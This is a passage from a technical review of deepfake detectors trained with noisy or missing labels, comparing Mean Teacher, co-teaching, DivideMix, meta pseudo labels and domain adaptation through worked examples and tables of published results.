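A teacher that fits these labels gives all the faces a score of 0.38, so the rule deletes all 38 "fake" labels, all of which are correct. Of the 62 labels that remain, 57 are wrong, so filtering has raised the share of wrong labels from 57% to 92%.

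The teacher could avoid this if it had learned to recognise the pattern from other, correctly labelled fakes. That might happen early in training, before memorisation sets in. But if only one good forgery method produces the pattern, there will be no such fakes to learn from.

### Mean Teacher on unlabelled forged faces

Few studies apply Mean Teacher directly to weakly labelled forged faces. Semi-supervised learning in general came late to face forgery detection. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data from Unknown Sources via Dual-Path Guidance* (2025) presents its method, which relies on pseudo-labels, as the first to use unlabelled data effectively for this task.

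Facial expressions are an easier subject. *A Multi-task Mean Teacher for Semi-supervised Facial Affective Behavior Analysis* (2021) trains on 144 face videos with all three kinds of label it needs and 297 with only one or two. It alters the brightness of the teacher's pictures, which doesn't change the expression.

The closest use of Mean Teacher on forgeries is in *Iterative Collaborative Source-free Adaptation for Unseen Face Forgery Detection* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2026). It starts with five detectors, each trained on a correctly labelled dataset of faces from a different forgery method. The aim is to adapt them to a sixth method using unlabelled faces, without the original training data.

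Each detector has its own teacher, averaged with a decay of 0.996, so the last 173 training steps make up about half of the average. The teacher scores a face that is either unaltered or flipped. The student is given a version that may also be blurred, resized, recoloured or compressed, and is trained to match the teacher's score. A second, weaker loss pulls each student towards the predictions of the other four detectors, with more weight on those that seem reliable for that face.

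The consistency loss uses no labels, so a detector could minimise it by giving every face the same score. Huang and colleagues guard against this by centring the teacher's outputs, which means subtracting their running average before using them as targets.

They tested 18 forgery methods from DF40 in turn. The table gives the AUC over frames for the three largest gains, the three largest losses and the average:

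| New forgery method | Before adaptation | After |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.575 | 0.953 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 0.467 | 0.608 |
| SadTalker | 0.960 | 0.934 |
| FaceDancer | 0.748 | 0.721 |
| Wav2Lip | 0.676 | 0.641 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.857 | 0.920 |

The three large gains are all on generators that make the whole picture. For the six generators of this kind, the averaged teacher alone raised the mean AUC from 0.740 to 0.904, and the loss that uses the other detectors brought it to 0.923. Huang and colleagues suggest that such fakes have traces all over the image, so detectors trained on different methods can each find some of them. The gain on face swaps was small, from 0.893 to 0.909, and the average fell slightly on altered expressions and lip movements.

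This is good evidence that an averaged teacher can work on forged faces without labels. Most of the seven general adaptation methods tried for comparison did worse than leaving the detectors unadapted. But the AUC was measured on the same faces the detectors adapted to, so it doesn't show how well they would do on the next batch from the same forger.

Centring may also cause errors outside the laboratory, for example on a social network, where most faces are real. The method needs centring, because the mean AUC on the six generators fell to 0.762 without it. But suppose only 5% of the faces are fake, with log-odds averaging 2 for fakes and −2 for real faces. The overall average is then −1.8. Subtracting it moves a real face at −1.5 up to 0.3, and the method's next step multiplies that by ten, which gives a target of 0.95. The student would learn that this real face is fake, and the same could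 happen with many other real faces.

### Averaged teachers in detectors that trust their labels

Several other forgery detectors contain an averaged teacher but use it for a different purpose. In *Explainable Deepfake Detection with Feature-robust Augmentation and Evidence-grounded Explanation Optimization*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) train a detector to cope with poor picture quality. Their images show people in whole scenes as well as close up. During training, they degrade each picture with a random mix of blur, resizing, noise, compression, colour changes and pasted text or images.

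The student sees the clean picture and its degraded versions, while the teacher, with a decay of 0.99, sees only the clean one. The consistency loss is the squared distance between the two networks' features, the lists of numbers from which a network computes its score:

L = ‖ z_student(degraded picture) − z_teacher(clean picture) ‖²

They add this, with a weight of 0.2, to the cross-entropy on the labels and to a loss that pulls pictures with the same label together. Both label-based losses treat every label as correct. The challenge they built the detector for supplied 450,000 labelled training images, so labels were not scarce either.

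The ablation used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. It was 0.882 without degraded pictures, 0.940 with them and 0.959 with the averaged teacher as well. Replacing the teacher with the loss that groups pictures by label gave the same 0.959, and using both gave 0.972. The teacher therefore helps, but much less than the degraded pictures. The team won the challenge on the combined score for detection and written explanations, although the runner-up had the better detection score.

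*Beyond the Prior Forgery Knowledge* (Luo, Kong et al., 2023) also uses an averaged teacher with trusted labels. The student processes one frame of a video, while the teacher processes another frame of the same video and the matching frame from its real or fake counterpart. Training pulls the student's representation towards the teacher's representation of the same video and pushes it away from that of the counterpart. This requires knowing which video is the original, so it wouldn't work on faces gathered online.

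Some detectors have a "teacher" that isn't an averaged copy of the student. In *Learning to Mask* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2022), the teacher picks out the quarter of the face's features that it relies on most, and the program hides them from the student, which has to find other traces. Both networks train on the labels. This gave an AUC of 0.814 on Celeb-DF, but hiding features at random gave 0.810, so the teacher's choice made little difference.

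Ordinary distillation differs again because a separate network, usually one that has finished training, supplies the targets. In *Not Every Cue Is Evidence* (2026), for example, teachers with 3 to 38 billion parameters train a student with 8 billion to detect forgeries. Distillation transfers what the teacher has learned, including anything it learned from wrong labels. None of these designs checks whether a label is right, so their results give little indication of how an averaged teacher would cope with wrong labels.

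### When the teacher repeats the student's mistakes

The teacher's targets come from the student's own past, which exposes the method to confirmation bias. Tarvainen and Valpola warn that this bias dominates when λ is too large. If both networks score a new kind of fake 0.2, and a few correctly labelled examples raise the student's score to 0.5, the consistency loss pulls it back towards 0.2. With a large enough λ, the student learns almost nothing from the labels. In their house-number tests, λ worked well over about a tenfold range, and results quickly got worse outside it.

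An unfamiliar forgery method makes this more likely. *Test-Time Curriculum for Open-Set AIGC Detection* (2026), which adapts detectors of AI-generated images while they are in use, notes that unseen generators can lead to biased pseudo-labels and unstable adaptation. Its method starts with reliable examples, balanced between real and fake, and adds harder ones later.

Averaging gives only limited protection against the student's errors, because the teacher follows the student closely. If the student's weights drift steadily in one direction, the teacher trails by α/(1 − α) steps, where α is the decay. This is 99 steps for a decay of 0.99 and 999 for 0.999. An error that lasts longer than that ends up in both networks.

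Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the result on ordinary photographs. They took a network trained on clean pictures and let it adapt, without labels, to a long series of blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged ones. The figures are the student's accuracy with a consistency loss:

| Teacher | One pass | Twenty passes |
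|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Running average, decay 0.999 | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Original network, never updated | 28.8% | 31.3% |

The averaged teacher seems to work after one pass, but after twenty the network is worse than if it had never adapted. The original network's shrinking share of the teacher helps to explain this. After n steps that share is αⁿ, so with a decay α of 0.999 it falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and to 0.005% after 10,000. By then, nothing keeps the teacher close to what the original network learned from labelled data. A slower decay of 0.9999 did better than a frozen teacher over twenty passes but much worse over a hundred, so it only delayed the collapse.

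*DESA-TTA* (2026), an object detection method, adjusts the averaging rate for each picture and pulls the student back towards the original network when it has drifted too far.

Huang and colleagues saw no such collapse on forged faces, but their runs were short. On the six whole-picture generators, mean AUC rose from 0.911 after one round to 0.928 after eight and was 0.926 after ten. A platform that let its detector adapt to new uploads for months would be closer to Sójka and colleagues' experiment. Mean Teacher in its original form has some protection because it keeps training on labelled faces, but unreliable labels weaken that protection.

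### Alterations that erase the forgery trace

Blurring a fake doesn't make it real, but it can remove the only sign that it is fake. Luo and colleagues list which traces common alterations suppress:

| Alteration | Trace it can hide |
|---|---|
| Blur, shrinking, compression | Fine detail, such as regular pixel patterns |
| Random colour changes | A mismatch in colour between the new face and its surroundings |
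| Added noise | Differences in the picture's own noise |
| Shuffling parts of the picture | A mismatch in identity between the inner and outer face |

Suppose the only trace in a fake is a fine seam, and blurring removes it. A blurred fake then looks just like a blurred real face, so the detector has to give them the same score. To satisfy the consistency loss completely, it must also give each clean face the same score as its blurred copy. All four scores are then equal, so the detector can't use the seam, even in a clean picture where it is visible.

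How quickly this happens depends on which network is given the blurred picture. Suppose the teacher scores clean fakes 0.9 but can't distinguish real from fake when faces are blurred, so it scores all blurred faces 0.5. If it is given a blurred view half the time, the average target for a clean fake is 0.7. Once the student has learned that score and the teacher's scores have come to match, the next target is 0.6, then 0.55, and so on towards 0.5. Correct labels would counteract this, but unlabelled faces have none. Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both avoid this particular loop by giving the teacher pictures without blur or compression.

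The alterations can still be useful. When Huang and colleagues gave the student only flipped faces, without blur, compression or colour changes, the mean AUC on the six generators fell from 0.923 to 0.865. Those fakes evidently have traces that survive the alterations, and the student learns to rely on them. Luo and colleagues also suppress traces, to stop the detector from depending on one obvious flaw that the next forgery method may not have. *DIP* (Nie, Ni and colleagues, 2024) does the same, and also drops and repeats video frames to disguise unnatural motion. Luo and colleagues alter a real face and its fake counterpart in the same way, because otherwise the detector could learn to recognise the alteration instead of the forgery.

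Alteration helps only up to a point. When Xu and colleagues trained their detector without an averaged teacher, adding more kinds of degradation at first made it more accurate, and then less accurate.

The danger is greatest for fakes that fool annotators but leave a regular pattern in the pixels, because blur and compression can remove the pattern that would have let a network correct the label. A developer can test for this by applying an alteration to every face in a labelled set and training a detector on the result. If the detector can't beat an AUC of 0.5, it has found no usable trace in the altered faces. But the test requires labelled fakes from the same forgery method, which may not exist for a new method.

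## Filtering wrong labels: the detector of Qiao and colleagues

Filtering with an averaged teacher deletes correct labels when most fakes from one good forgery method carry the label "real". Qiao and colleagues, in *Deepfake Detection Fighting against Noisy Label Attack* (2024), add something that the teacher lacks: fakes whose labels are certain. They assume that some training labels are wrong, either because labellers made mistakes or because someone tampered with the data. (Tampering can be hard to notice, since corrupted training data can compromise a detector without lowering its accuracy on ordinary images, as *Where the Devil Hides* (2025) reports.)

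Their detector has three parts:

1. A generator blends training faces into new faces that are certain to be fake.
2. A contrastive learner compares the features of faces and picks out those whose labels look wrong.
3. A purification step corrects the suspect labels and returns the faces to training.

Qiao and colleagues' abstract describes the detector as "remarkably better than its competitors" when labels are wrong. The abstract gives no noise rates, datasets or accuracies, so readers can't tell from it how large the advantage is or whether the tests included labelling errors that occur mostly on convincing fakes.

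### Fakes with certain labels

A program can blend two training pictures, as face-swapping software does in its last step. The result is always fake, because blending alters a real picture, and a forgery mislabelled "real" is still a forgery after blending. The blended faces are therefore all correctly labelled "fake", however many of the originals are mislabelled.

The idea is older than this detector. *DFGC 2021* (2021), the report of a deepfake contest, describes a winning detector whose developers made extra training fakes by blending. They took this technique from Face X-ray, which detects the edge of the pasted region. They also used existing deepfakes as material, because those already contain other traces of manipulation and Celeb-DF has far more fakes than real faces.

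Certain fakes can overturn a wrong majority. In the earlier example of 100 faces with a shared pixel pattern, only 38 of the 95 fakes had the label "fake", so the detector scored every face 0.38. If the developer adds n blended faces with the same pattern, the score becomes

(38 + n) / (100 + n)

which passes 0.5 once n is above 24. With 100 blended faces it is 0.69. The filter then suspects the 62 "real" labels, and 57 of those are indeed wrong.

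This only works if the blended faces have the pattern. Blending two real photographs creates an edge but not the traces of a particular forgery method. Blending in part of a forged face may preserve those traces, and Qiao and colleagues' generator does make its blends from the possibly mislabelled faces. Edges don't help detect a face that a model generated whole, because nothing was pasted into it.

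Blending also can't produce faces that are certain to be real. Altering a forged face can't make it genuine, so the faces labelled "real" still include every fake that the labellers missed.

### Comparing features and switching labels

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to faces of the same class and different features to faces of different classes. A typical loss for one matching pair is

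L = −log [ exp(s⁺/T) / Σ exp(s/T) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity of the matching pair, the sum runs over that pair and the non-matching ones, and T is a constant. With T = 0.5, a similarity of 0.8 to the match and 0.2 to a single non-match gives a loss of 0.26. Swapping the two similarities raises the loss to 1.46.

Ordinary contrastive learning relies on the labels to decide which faces match, so labelling a fake as real pulls its features towards those of the real faces. A simple filter could use the faces known to be fake as a fixed reference and flag any "real" face whose features are closer to theirs than to those of the other "real" faces. Qiao and colleagues' learner uses both blending edges and other forgery traces, but their abstract omits the exact rule.

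With only two classes, correcting a label means switching it, which is riskier than discarding it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 faces have wrong labels, and a filter flags 100 faces, of which 60 are really mislabelled:

| Action | Labels left | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Discard the flagged faces | 900 | 40 | 4.4% |
| Switch the flagged labels | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

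Switching corrects 60 labels but makes 40 correct ones wrong. If fewer than half of the flagged labels are wrong, switching adds more errors than it removes.

### Co-teaching: keeping the examples with small losses

General-purpose filters usually use the loss, on the theory that a network learns correct labels before it memorises wrong ones. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks with different starting weights. In each batch, each network picks the pictures on which its loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. A network that picked its own training examples would tend to keep choosing the wrong labels it had already learned. Two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

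The share of each batch that they keep in epoch t (the t-th pass through the data) is

R(t) = 1 − τ · min(t/10, 1)

where τ is the share of wrong labels, which Han and colleagues assume is known. With 45% wrong labels, the networks keep 95.5% of each batch in the first epoch and 55% from the tenth onwards. The share falls early so that the wrong labels are gone before the networks memorise them.

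Han and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The version of MentorNet they used for comparison also selects examples with small losses, but its selection errors feed back into its own training.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all classes | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| 50%, spread over all classes | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
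| 45%, all to one similar class | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |

The last row is the closest to deepfake detection, where there are only two labels, so a wrong label is always the other one. Most of the gain in that row comes from selecting examples with small losses, and exchanging the selections adds nearly 7 points.

A rival method estimates the noise rates and adjusts the predictions for them. It scored 98.8% at 20% noise, beating co-teaching, but only 0.2% in the last row, probably because it got the direction of the errors wrong. Co-teaching avoids that risk but requires the user to specify how many labels to drop. This number is rarely known for faces gathered online, and it differs between real and fake faces.

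### DivideMix: treating the suspects as unlabelled

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, estimate the split from the losses themselves:

1. Train two networks on all the labels for a short time (10 epochs on CIFAR-10).
2. Compute each network's loss on every training picture and fit two bell curves to the losses, one for the low values and one for the high ones.
3. For each picture, calculate w, the probability that its loss belongs to the lower curve.
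4. Keep the label if w is at least 0.5. Otherwise discard the label but keep the picture.
5. Give each network the split that the other one produced, train on both groups, and repeat from step 2.

A label that passes the filter still supplies only part of the training target. For a kept label y, the target is wy + (1 − w)p, where w is the label's weight and p is the network's own score. With a label of "fake" (y = 1), a weight of 0.6 and a score of 0.3, the target is 0.72. For a picture with a suspect label, the target is the average score of both networks over several altered copies of the picture. A sharpening step then moves each target q closer to 0 or 1. With two classes and the published settings, the new target is q²/(q² + (1 − q)²), which turns 0.72 into 0.87.

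Li, Socher and Hoi found that the split can fail when examples of one class are mislabelled as a similar class. The networks memorise such errors during the first few epochs, so nearly all the losses shrink towards zero and the two curves can no longer separate wrong labels from correct ones. To prevent this, Li and colleagues penalise confident predictions during those epochs. Labels that people give to faces by eye probably need the same precaution, since most of the errors are fakes labelled "real".

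DivideMix also pushes the average prediction towards equal shares of all classes, to stop the networks from putting every picture in one class. When few of the faces are forged, this safeguard could push real faces towards "fake", as could the centring in Huang and colleagues' method.

The general approach works well on ordinary photographs. Li and Zhu surveyed methods for handling noisy labels and conclude that the methods based on semi-supervised learning do best.

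### Six faces and their losses

The following small example shows how these filters can go wrong. Only face F has a wrong label.

| Face | Label | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: real | Real | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B: real | Real | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| C: clumsy fake | Fake | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| D: average fake | Fake | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| E: convincing fake | Fake | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| F: average fake | Real | 0.80 | 1.61 |

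One label in six is wrong, so co-teaching with the correct noise rate drops the face with the highest loss, which is E, even though E's label is right. It keeps F and continues to train on F's wrong label.

DivideMix fits one curve to the four low losses and another to the two high ones, so it discards the labels of both E and F. If the two networks give the same scores, F gets a sharpened target of 0.94, which corrects its label. But E gets a target of 0.01, which trains the networks to classify the convincing fake as real. After filtering, the set still has one wrong label, but it is now on the most useful fake instead of an average one.

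A second network doesn't necessarily prevent this. It can correct mistakes caused by random starting weights or the order of the batches, but if E is difficult because its traces are faint, both networks will probably get it wrong. The certain fakes in Qiao and colleagues' method could help if some have similarly faint traces, because E's features would then resemble theirs.

### How well filters find wrong labels

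Pickler and colleagues let each filter flag exactly as many labels as were wrong and counted the wrong ones that it missed. Because the two numbers are equal, the share of wrong labels missed is also the share of flagged labels that were correct. The table compares the loss at the end of training, the measure that co-teaching and DivideMix use, with a filter that averages the network's predictions over all epochs:

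| Data | Wrong labels | Missed, final loss | Missed, averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, errors all to one class | 20% | 13.3% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 9% | 33.9% | 23.4% |
| Food photographs from the web | 18.5% | 43.8% | 35.1% |
| Credit card fraud, two classes | 20% | 13.6% | 11.5% |

Averaging helps in every row, and SELF's rule is similar to this filter. But naturally occurring errors are much harder to find than random ones. On the food photographs, more than a third of the labels that the better filter flagged as wrong were correct.

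The best filter in the table ranks examples by how far the strongest competing class is ahead of the labelled one, instead of by their loss. This can change the ranking when there are several classes, but not when there are only two, such as real and fake. A deepfake detector can therefore gain from the averaging but not from the change of measure.

None of the data shows faces. Pickler and colleagues also assume that a specialist relabels every flagged example correctly, but there may be no such specialist for convincing forgeries. In one class of a set of clothing pictures, which has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, most of the filters did no better than picking labels at random. The same could happen with the output of a forgery method that fools most annotators.

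### Telling hard examples from mislabelled ones

No cut-off on the loss can separate E from F. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) notes that, in general, a strict cut-off discards many correctly labelled but difficult pictures, while a loose one lets in many wrong labels. It proposes tracking how the network's confidence changes during training. If confidence in the given label keeps rising relative to every other class, the label is probably correct. Confidence in E's label might rise from 0.10 to 0.20 and then 0.35 as the network learns the faint trace from similar fakes, while confidence in F's label, "real", stays low or falls. But confidence in F's label will also rise once the network starts to memorise it, so the trend is informative only before then.

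*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) instead counts how often the network's prediction has disagreed with the label during training. Unlike the loss, this count remains useful after the network has memorised the labels, because it includes the early epochs. In a test on CIFAR-10, where 40% of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on the picture, a fixed cut-off on the loss selected 41% of the correctly labelled pictures at epoch 10 but only 18% at epoch 60.

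Tests like this one may still overstate how well the filters work. Li and Zhu point out that artificial errors of this kind resemble the mistakes of neural networks rather than those of people.

A filter can discard correctly labelled images from rare, difficult classes. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested co-teaching on pictures of skin conditions with 20% wrong labels. The filter kept almost all the correctly labelled pictures of the most common condition. For two rarer conditions, it discarded every correctly labelled picture early in training, and the network's accuracy on both was zero. These discarded pictures had higher losses than most of the wrongly labelled ones.

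A rare forgery method could disappear from the training data in the same way, and the loss would be harder to notice. Skin conditions have separate labels, so a developer can see that the accuracy on one of them is zero, or keep a fixed share of each. A detector's training set labels all forgeries "fake", so keeping a fixed share of the fakes would not protect a rare method unless the developer knew which faces it had made.

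Filtering, like an averaged teacher, is most likely to work when the network can learn a fake's traces from other correctly labelled faces. Blended faces can add to these examples if they carry the same traces.

### Giving hard examples more weight

A filter gives less influence to examples with high losses. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) do roughly the opposite in *Tutor-Student Reinforcement Learning*. Their "student" is a deepfake detector, and their "tutor" is a second network that gives each training face a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the face's loss.

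The tutor's inputs are the face's features, the student's confidence, whether the student's prediction matches the label, a running average of the loss on that face, and how often the prediction has changed from wrong to right. The tutor learns by trial and reward. It receives +1 if a misclassified face is classified correctly after an update, and −1 if the reverse happens. Otherwise, it receives a smaller reward or penalty that depends on the change in confidence. Before this, the tutor learns to imitate a fixed rule that favours moderate losses, and the student trains with equal weights, so that neither starts from random behaviour.

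Lei and colleagues call a face hard if its running average loss is above 0.7. With the tutor, the share of hard faces fell much faster than in ordinary training. This drop could reflect memorisation, so results on new forgeries are better evidence. They added the tutor to six existing detectors, trained them on FaceForensics++ and tested them on four other collections and eight face-swapping methods from DF40. The average AUC rose for all six detectors in both tests. The best detector, Effort, improved from 0.886 to 0.903 on the other collections and from 0.920 to 0.942 on DF40.

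The gains were uneven. Of the 72 individual comparisons, 20 got worse. These are some of the AUCs for CORE, the detector with the largest average gain on DF40:

| Forgery method | Without tutor | With tutor |
|---|---|---|
| SimSwap | 0.700 | 0.858 |
| FaceDancer | 0.741 | 0.855 |
| FSGAN | 0.942 | 0.923 |
| e4s | 0.658 | 0.537 |
| Average of all eight | 0.814 | 0.855 |

On e4s, the detector did little better than guessing, so focusing more on the hard fakes in one collection evidently doesn't help with every new kind of fake. The fixed rule alone raised the average only to 0.817, so nearly all of the gain came from adjusting the weights as the student learned.

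FaceForensics++ has nearly exact labels, so a high loss there almost always means a difficult face. With wrong labels, the tutor would also be rewarded for making the detector worse, because a prediction counts as correct whenever it matches the label. In the six-face example, the tutor would earn +1 for getting the student to recognise E as fake and another +1 for getting it to call F real. On labels that people assigned by eye, the tutor could therefore speed up the memorisation of wrong labels.

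Blended faces are certain to be fake, so a high loss on one can only mean that the face is hard to classify, rather than that its label is wrong. A developer could give these faces extra weight and filter only the rest.

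## Meta pseudo labels and domain adaptation: learning new forgeries from unlabelled faces

Filters can only check labels that already exist, and faces made with a new forgery method often have none. Their training labels have to come from a network that was not trained on that method, and two approaches try to limit that network's mistakes. Meta pseudo labels test whether the labels from this network, the teacher, helped the student network trained on them, and correct the teacher accordingly. Domain adaptation trains the detector to represent old and new faces in the same way, so that what it learned from the old ones also applies to the new ones.

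### One round of meta pseudo labels

*SupCon-MPL-DP* (2024) applies meta pseudo labels to forged faces. The method itself comes from Pham, Dai and colleagues, who published it in 2021 and passed 90% accuracy on ImageNet. The teacher starts as a detector that has already trained on labelled faces. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The teacher scores a batch of unlabelled faces and gives each one the likelier label, ŷ.
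2. The student takes one gradient step on those labels.
3. The program measures the student's loss on faces with trusted labels, before and after that step.
4. If the loss fell, the teacher becomes more confident in the labels it gave. If the loss rose, it becomes less confident.

Let x_u be the unlabelled faces, x the trusted ones with labels y, and CE the cross-entropy. The student, with weights θ_S, takes the step

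θ_S′ = θ_S − η ∇CE(ŷ, S(x_u))

where η is the step size. The feedback is the drop in the student's loss on the trusted faces:

h = CE(y, S(x; θ_S)) − CE(y, S(x; θ_S′))

The teacher's update combines this feedback with ordinary training on the trusted labels:

θ_T′ = θ_T − η [ h ∇CE(ŷ, T(x_u)) + ∇CE(y, T(x)) ]

Suppose the teacher scores an unlabelled face 0.3 and so labels it "real". If the student's loss on the trusted faces falls from 0.50 to 0.46, h is 0.04 and the teacher's score goes down. If the loss rises to 0.53, h is −0.03 and the score goes up. After enough rounds in which the loss rises, the score passes 0.5 and the label changes to "fake".

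*SupCon-MPL-DP* describes h with the opposite sign, as the later loss minus the earlier one. With the update above, that would reward the teacher for labels that harmed the student. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but if the code uses the same order, the teacher was rewarded for harmful labels in the experiments too.

The feedback is also coarse, because each batch of 448 unlabelled faces produces a single h. If 400 of the labels are right and 48 wrong, the student will probably improve, and the teacher then becomes more confident in all 448. The feedback can distinguish wrong labels from right ones only over many batches with different mixtures of faces.

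### When the feedback can't detect a wrong label

For a small step, h is approximately

h ≈ η ∇CE(ŷ, S(x_u)) · ∇CE(y, S(x))

The teacher receives a reward when its labels push the student's weights in the same direction as the trusted labels do. This reward is informative only if the student uses some of the same weights for the faces the teacher labels and the faces with trusted labels.

Take a very simple student that looks for two traces. Trace a is a blending edge, which all the old fakes have, and trace b is a pixel pattern that only a new forgery method leaves. The student's log-odds for "fake" are

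−2 + 4a + wb

with w = 0, because it has never seen the pattern. It scores old fakes 0.88, and both real faces and new fakes 0.12. The trusted set has equal numbers of real faces and old fakes.

The student lowers w if the teacher labels the new fakes "real" and raises it if the teacher labels them "fake". Neither change affects the loss on the trusted faces, because none of them has the pattern. The step also shifts the constant −2, but a small shift lowers the loss on one half of the trusted set by as much as it raises the loss on the other half. So h is zero whether the teacher's label is right or wrong.

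The feedback h can be worse than no feedback, because it can reinforce a wrong label. If the student scores trusted real faces 0.27 and trusted fakes 0.95, lowering every score slightly reduces the trusted loss. Training on the wrong label "real" can lower the scores in this way, which makes h positive and the teacher more confident in that label.

Real detectors have millions of weights, and old and new fakes probably share some traces, so the feedback will usually be of some use. But it is weakest for the forgeries that differ most from the old ones.

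### The supervised contrastive loss

SupCon-MPL adds a supervised contrastive loss much like the one in the previous section. It makes two altered copies of each picture, pairs each copy with every other copy in the batch that has the same label, and averages the loss over these pairs.

The teacher's encoder, which computes the features, trains this way on faces with trusted labels. The student's encoder trains on unlabelled faces grouped by the teacher's labels, so it also learns the teacher's mistakes. The feedback h reaches only the teacher's classifier, the last part of the network. It can change how the teacher classifies the traces its encoder already detects, but it can't train the encoder to detect new ones.

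### SupCon-MPL's results

The main experiment trained on three of the FaceForensics++ methods together with DFDC and Celeb-DF. It tested on those forgeries and on two unknown ones: NeuralTextures, the fourth method in FaceForensics++, and StyleGAN, a more recent generator that makes the whole face. The figures are accuracies:

| Method | Known forgeries | NeuralTextures | StyleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
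| Meta pseudo labels alone | 79.8% | 56.5% | 43.2% |
| Contrastive loss alone | 79.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| SupCon-MPL | 81.4% | 57.9% | 51.9% |

SupCon-MPL scores best in every column. But if the classes were balanced, its largest gain, 8.7 points on StyleGAN, only raises the detector from below chance to about chance. The unlabelled faces also came from the older collections, so the experiment tests how well the detector handles forgeries it has never seen, not whether it can learn a new forgery from unlabelled examples.

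Another experiment comes closer to answering that question, though it used meta pseudo labels without the contrastive loss. The team trained networks on labelled faces from three FaceForensics++ methods and unlabelled faces from the fourth, then tested them on the fourth. Across two networks and four choices of unlabelled method, accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points, and the highest of the eight accuracies was 66.2%.

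The faces were only 64 pixels wide, which may have destroyed fine traces. That can't be the whole explanation, because another method, which had some labels for the new forgery, did much better on FaceForensics++ faces of the same size.

### How many labelled faces from the new method?

Seraj, Singh and Chakraborty (2024), in *Semi-supervised Deep Domain Adaptation for Deepfake Detection*, start with a *source*, a known forgery method with plenty of labelled faces, and a *target*, a new method with few labels or none. They train an Xception network on three losses at once:

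L = L_labels + 5 L_domain + 25 L_align

The first is cross-entropy on all the labelled faces.

The second is adversarial. A small extra classifier predicts from a face's features whether it belongs to the source or the target. The rest of the network is trained to make that classifier fail, so it learns features that look alike in both. This step requires knowing only which collection a face came from, not whether it is fake.

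The third loss covers unlabelled target faces. The program compares the network's output for each one with its outputs for a group of real and a group of fake source faces, and turns the similarities into a probability p that the face belongs with the fakes. The loss is the entropy of that probability:

L_align = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The entropy is 0.67 when the predicted probability that a face is fake is p = 0.6, and 0.20 when p = 0.95, so minimising it pushes the network towards confident predictions. But the entropy is also 0.20 when p = 0.05, so a fake that the network confidently classifies as real adds no more to the loss than one it classifies correctly with the same confidence.

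Seraj and colleagues varied the number of labelled target images, with Deepfakes (a face-swapping method) as the source and Face2Face (which changes expressions) as the target. The baseline uses the adversarial loss but not the third one. The figures are F1 scores on the target:

| Labelled target images | Adversarial baseline | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.822 | 0.734 |
| 800 | 0.835 | 0.813 |
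| 1,600 | 0.860 | 0.895 |
| 2,400 | 0.871 | 0.923 |

The full method scores 9 points below the baseline with no target labels, and still slightly below it with 800. Seraj and colleagues call its performance without target labels impressive, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. But in the main tests, with 2,000 labelled images, the method beat the baseline on all six source-target pairs, by 2 to 5 points.

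The third loss is the most likely reason for both results. Removing it lowered the score from 0.914 to 0.873 when there were 2,000 target labels, so it helps once those labels have guided the network toward correct predictions. Without target labels, it probably makes the network more confident in its early mistakes.

Extra labelled images also helped much more than extra unlabelled ones. Tripling the labelled images from 800 to 2,400 added 11 points, while tripling the unlabelled images from 3,600 to 10,800 added 1.5.

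These labels were correct, and the target contained only one new forgery method. Seraj and colleagues took 50 frames from each video and counted images rather than videos, so the 1,600 labelled images could come from as few as 32 videos, which would take little work to label. But they don't say whether they kept all the frames from each video in the same set, and the test would be easier if frames from one video were in both the training and test sets.

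### DomainForensics: adapting in both directions

Lv, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DomainForensics*, use no target labels at all. Their *forward adaptation* trains on the source labels and an adversarial loss for 20 epochs, much as the baseline above does. They argue that this misses traces specific to the new forgery, and so they add 10 epochs of *backward adaptation*:

1. The detector from the first stage becomes the teacher, and a copy of it becomes the student.
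2. Both score the unlabelled target faces. The student trains to match the teacher's scores.
3. The adversarial loss continues, so that the student's features for old and new faces stay alike.
4. After each epoch, the program copies the student's weights to the teacher.

If the teacher scores a target face P and the student scores it P′, the matching loss is

L = −P log P′ − (1 − P) log(1 − P′)

The student can still learn even though it starts out identical to the teacher. As Lv and colleagues write the method, training can change the teacher's scores as well as the student's. When the two scores are equal, the loss is lowest if both are near 0 or 1, so it also encourages confident scores.

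Mean Teacher would average the student's weights in step 4. Lv and colleagues found that copying them outright worked better in both of their comparisons, and they suggest that this passes knowledge between the networks faster.

An earlier version of the paper, *DomainForensics* (2023), measures each stage on heavily compressed FaceForensics++ videos. The table gives AUC on the old and the new forgery for two source-target pairs:

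| Training | Deepfakes (old) | Face2Face (new) | NeuralTextures (old) | FaceSwap (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 0.993 | 0.580 | 0.876 | 0.535 |
| Forward adaptation | 0.993 | 0.865 | 0.879 | 0.845 |
| Both stages | 0.964 | 0.921 | 0.850 | 0.939 |
| Both, with entropy loss instead of matching | 0.749 | 0.550 | 0.557 | 0.507 |

These are large gains for a detector with no labels for the new forgery. Most of the improvement comes from the forward stage. In the last row, a loss that rewards confidence replaces the teacher's scores, and it ruins the detector on both forgeries. Seraj and colleagues also had trouble with a similar loss when they had no target labels.

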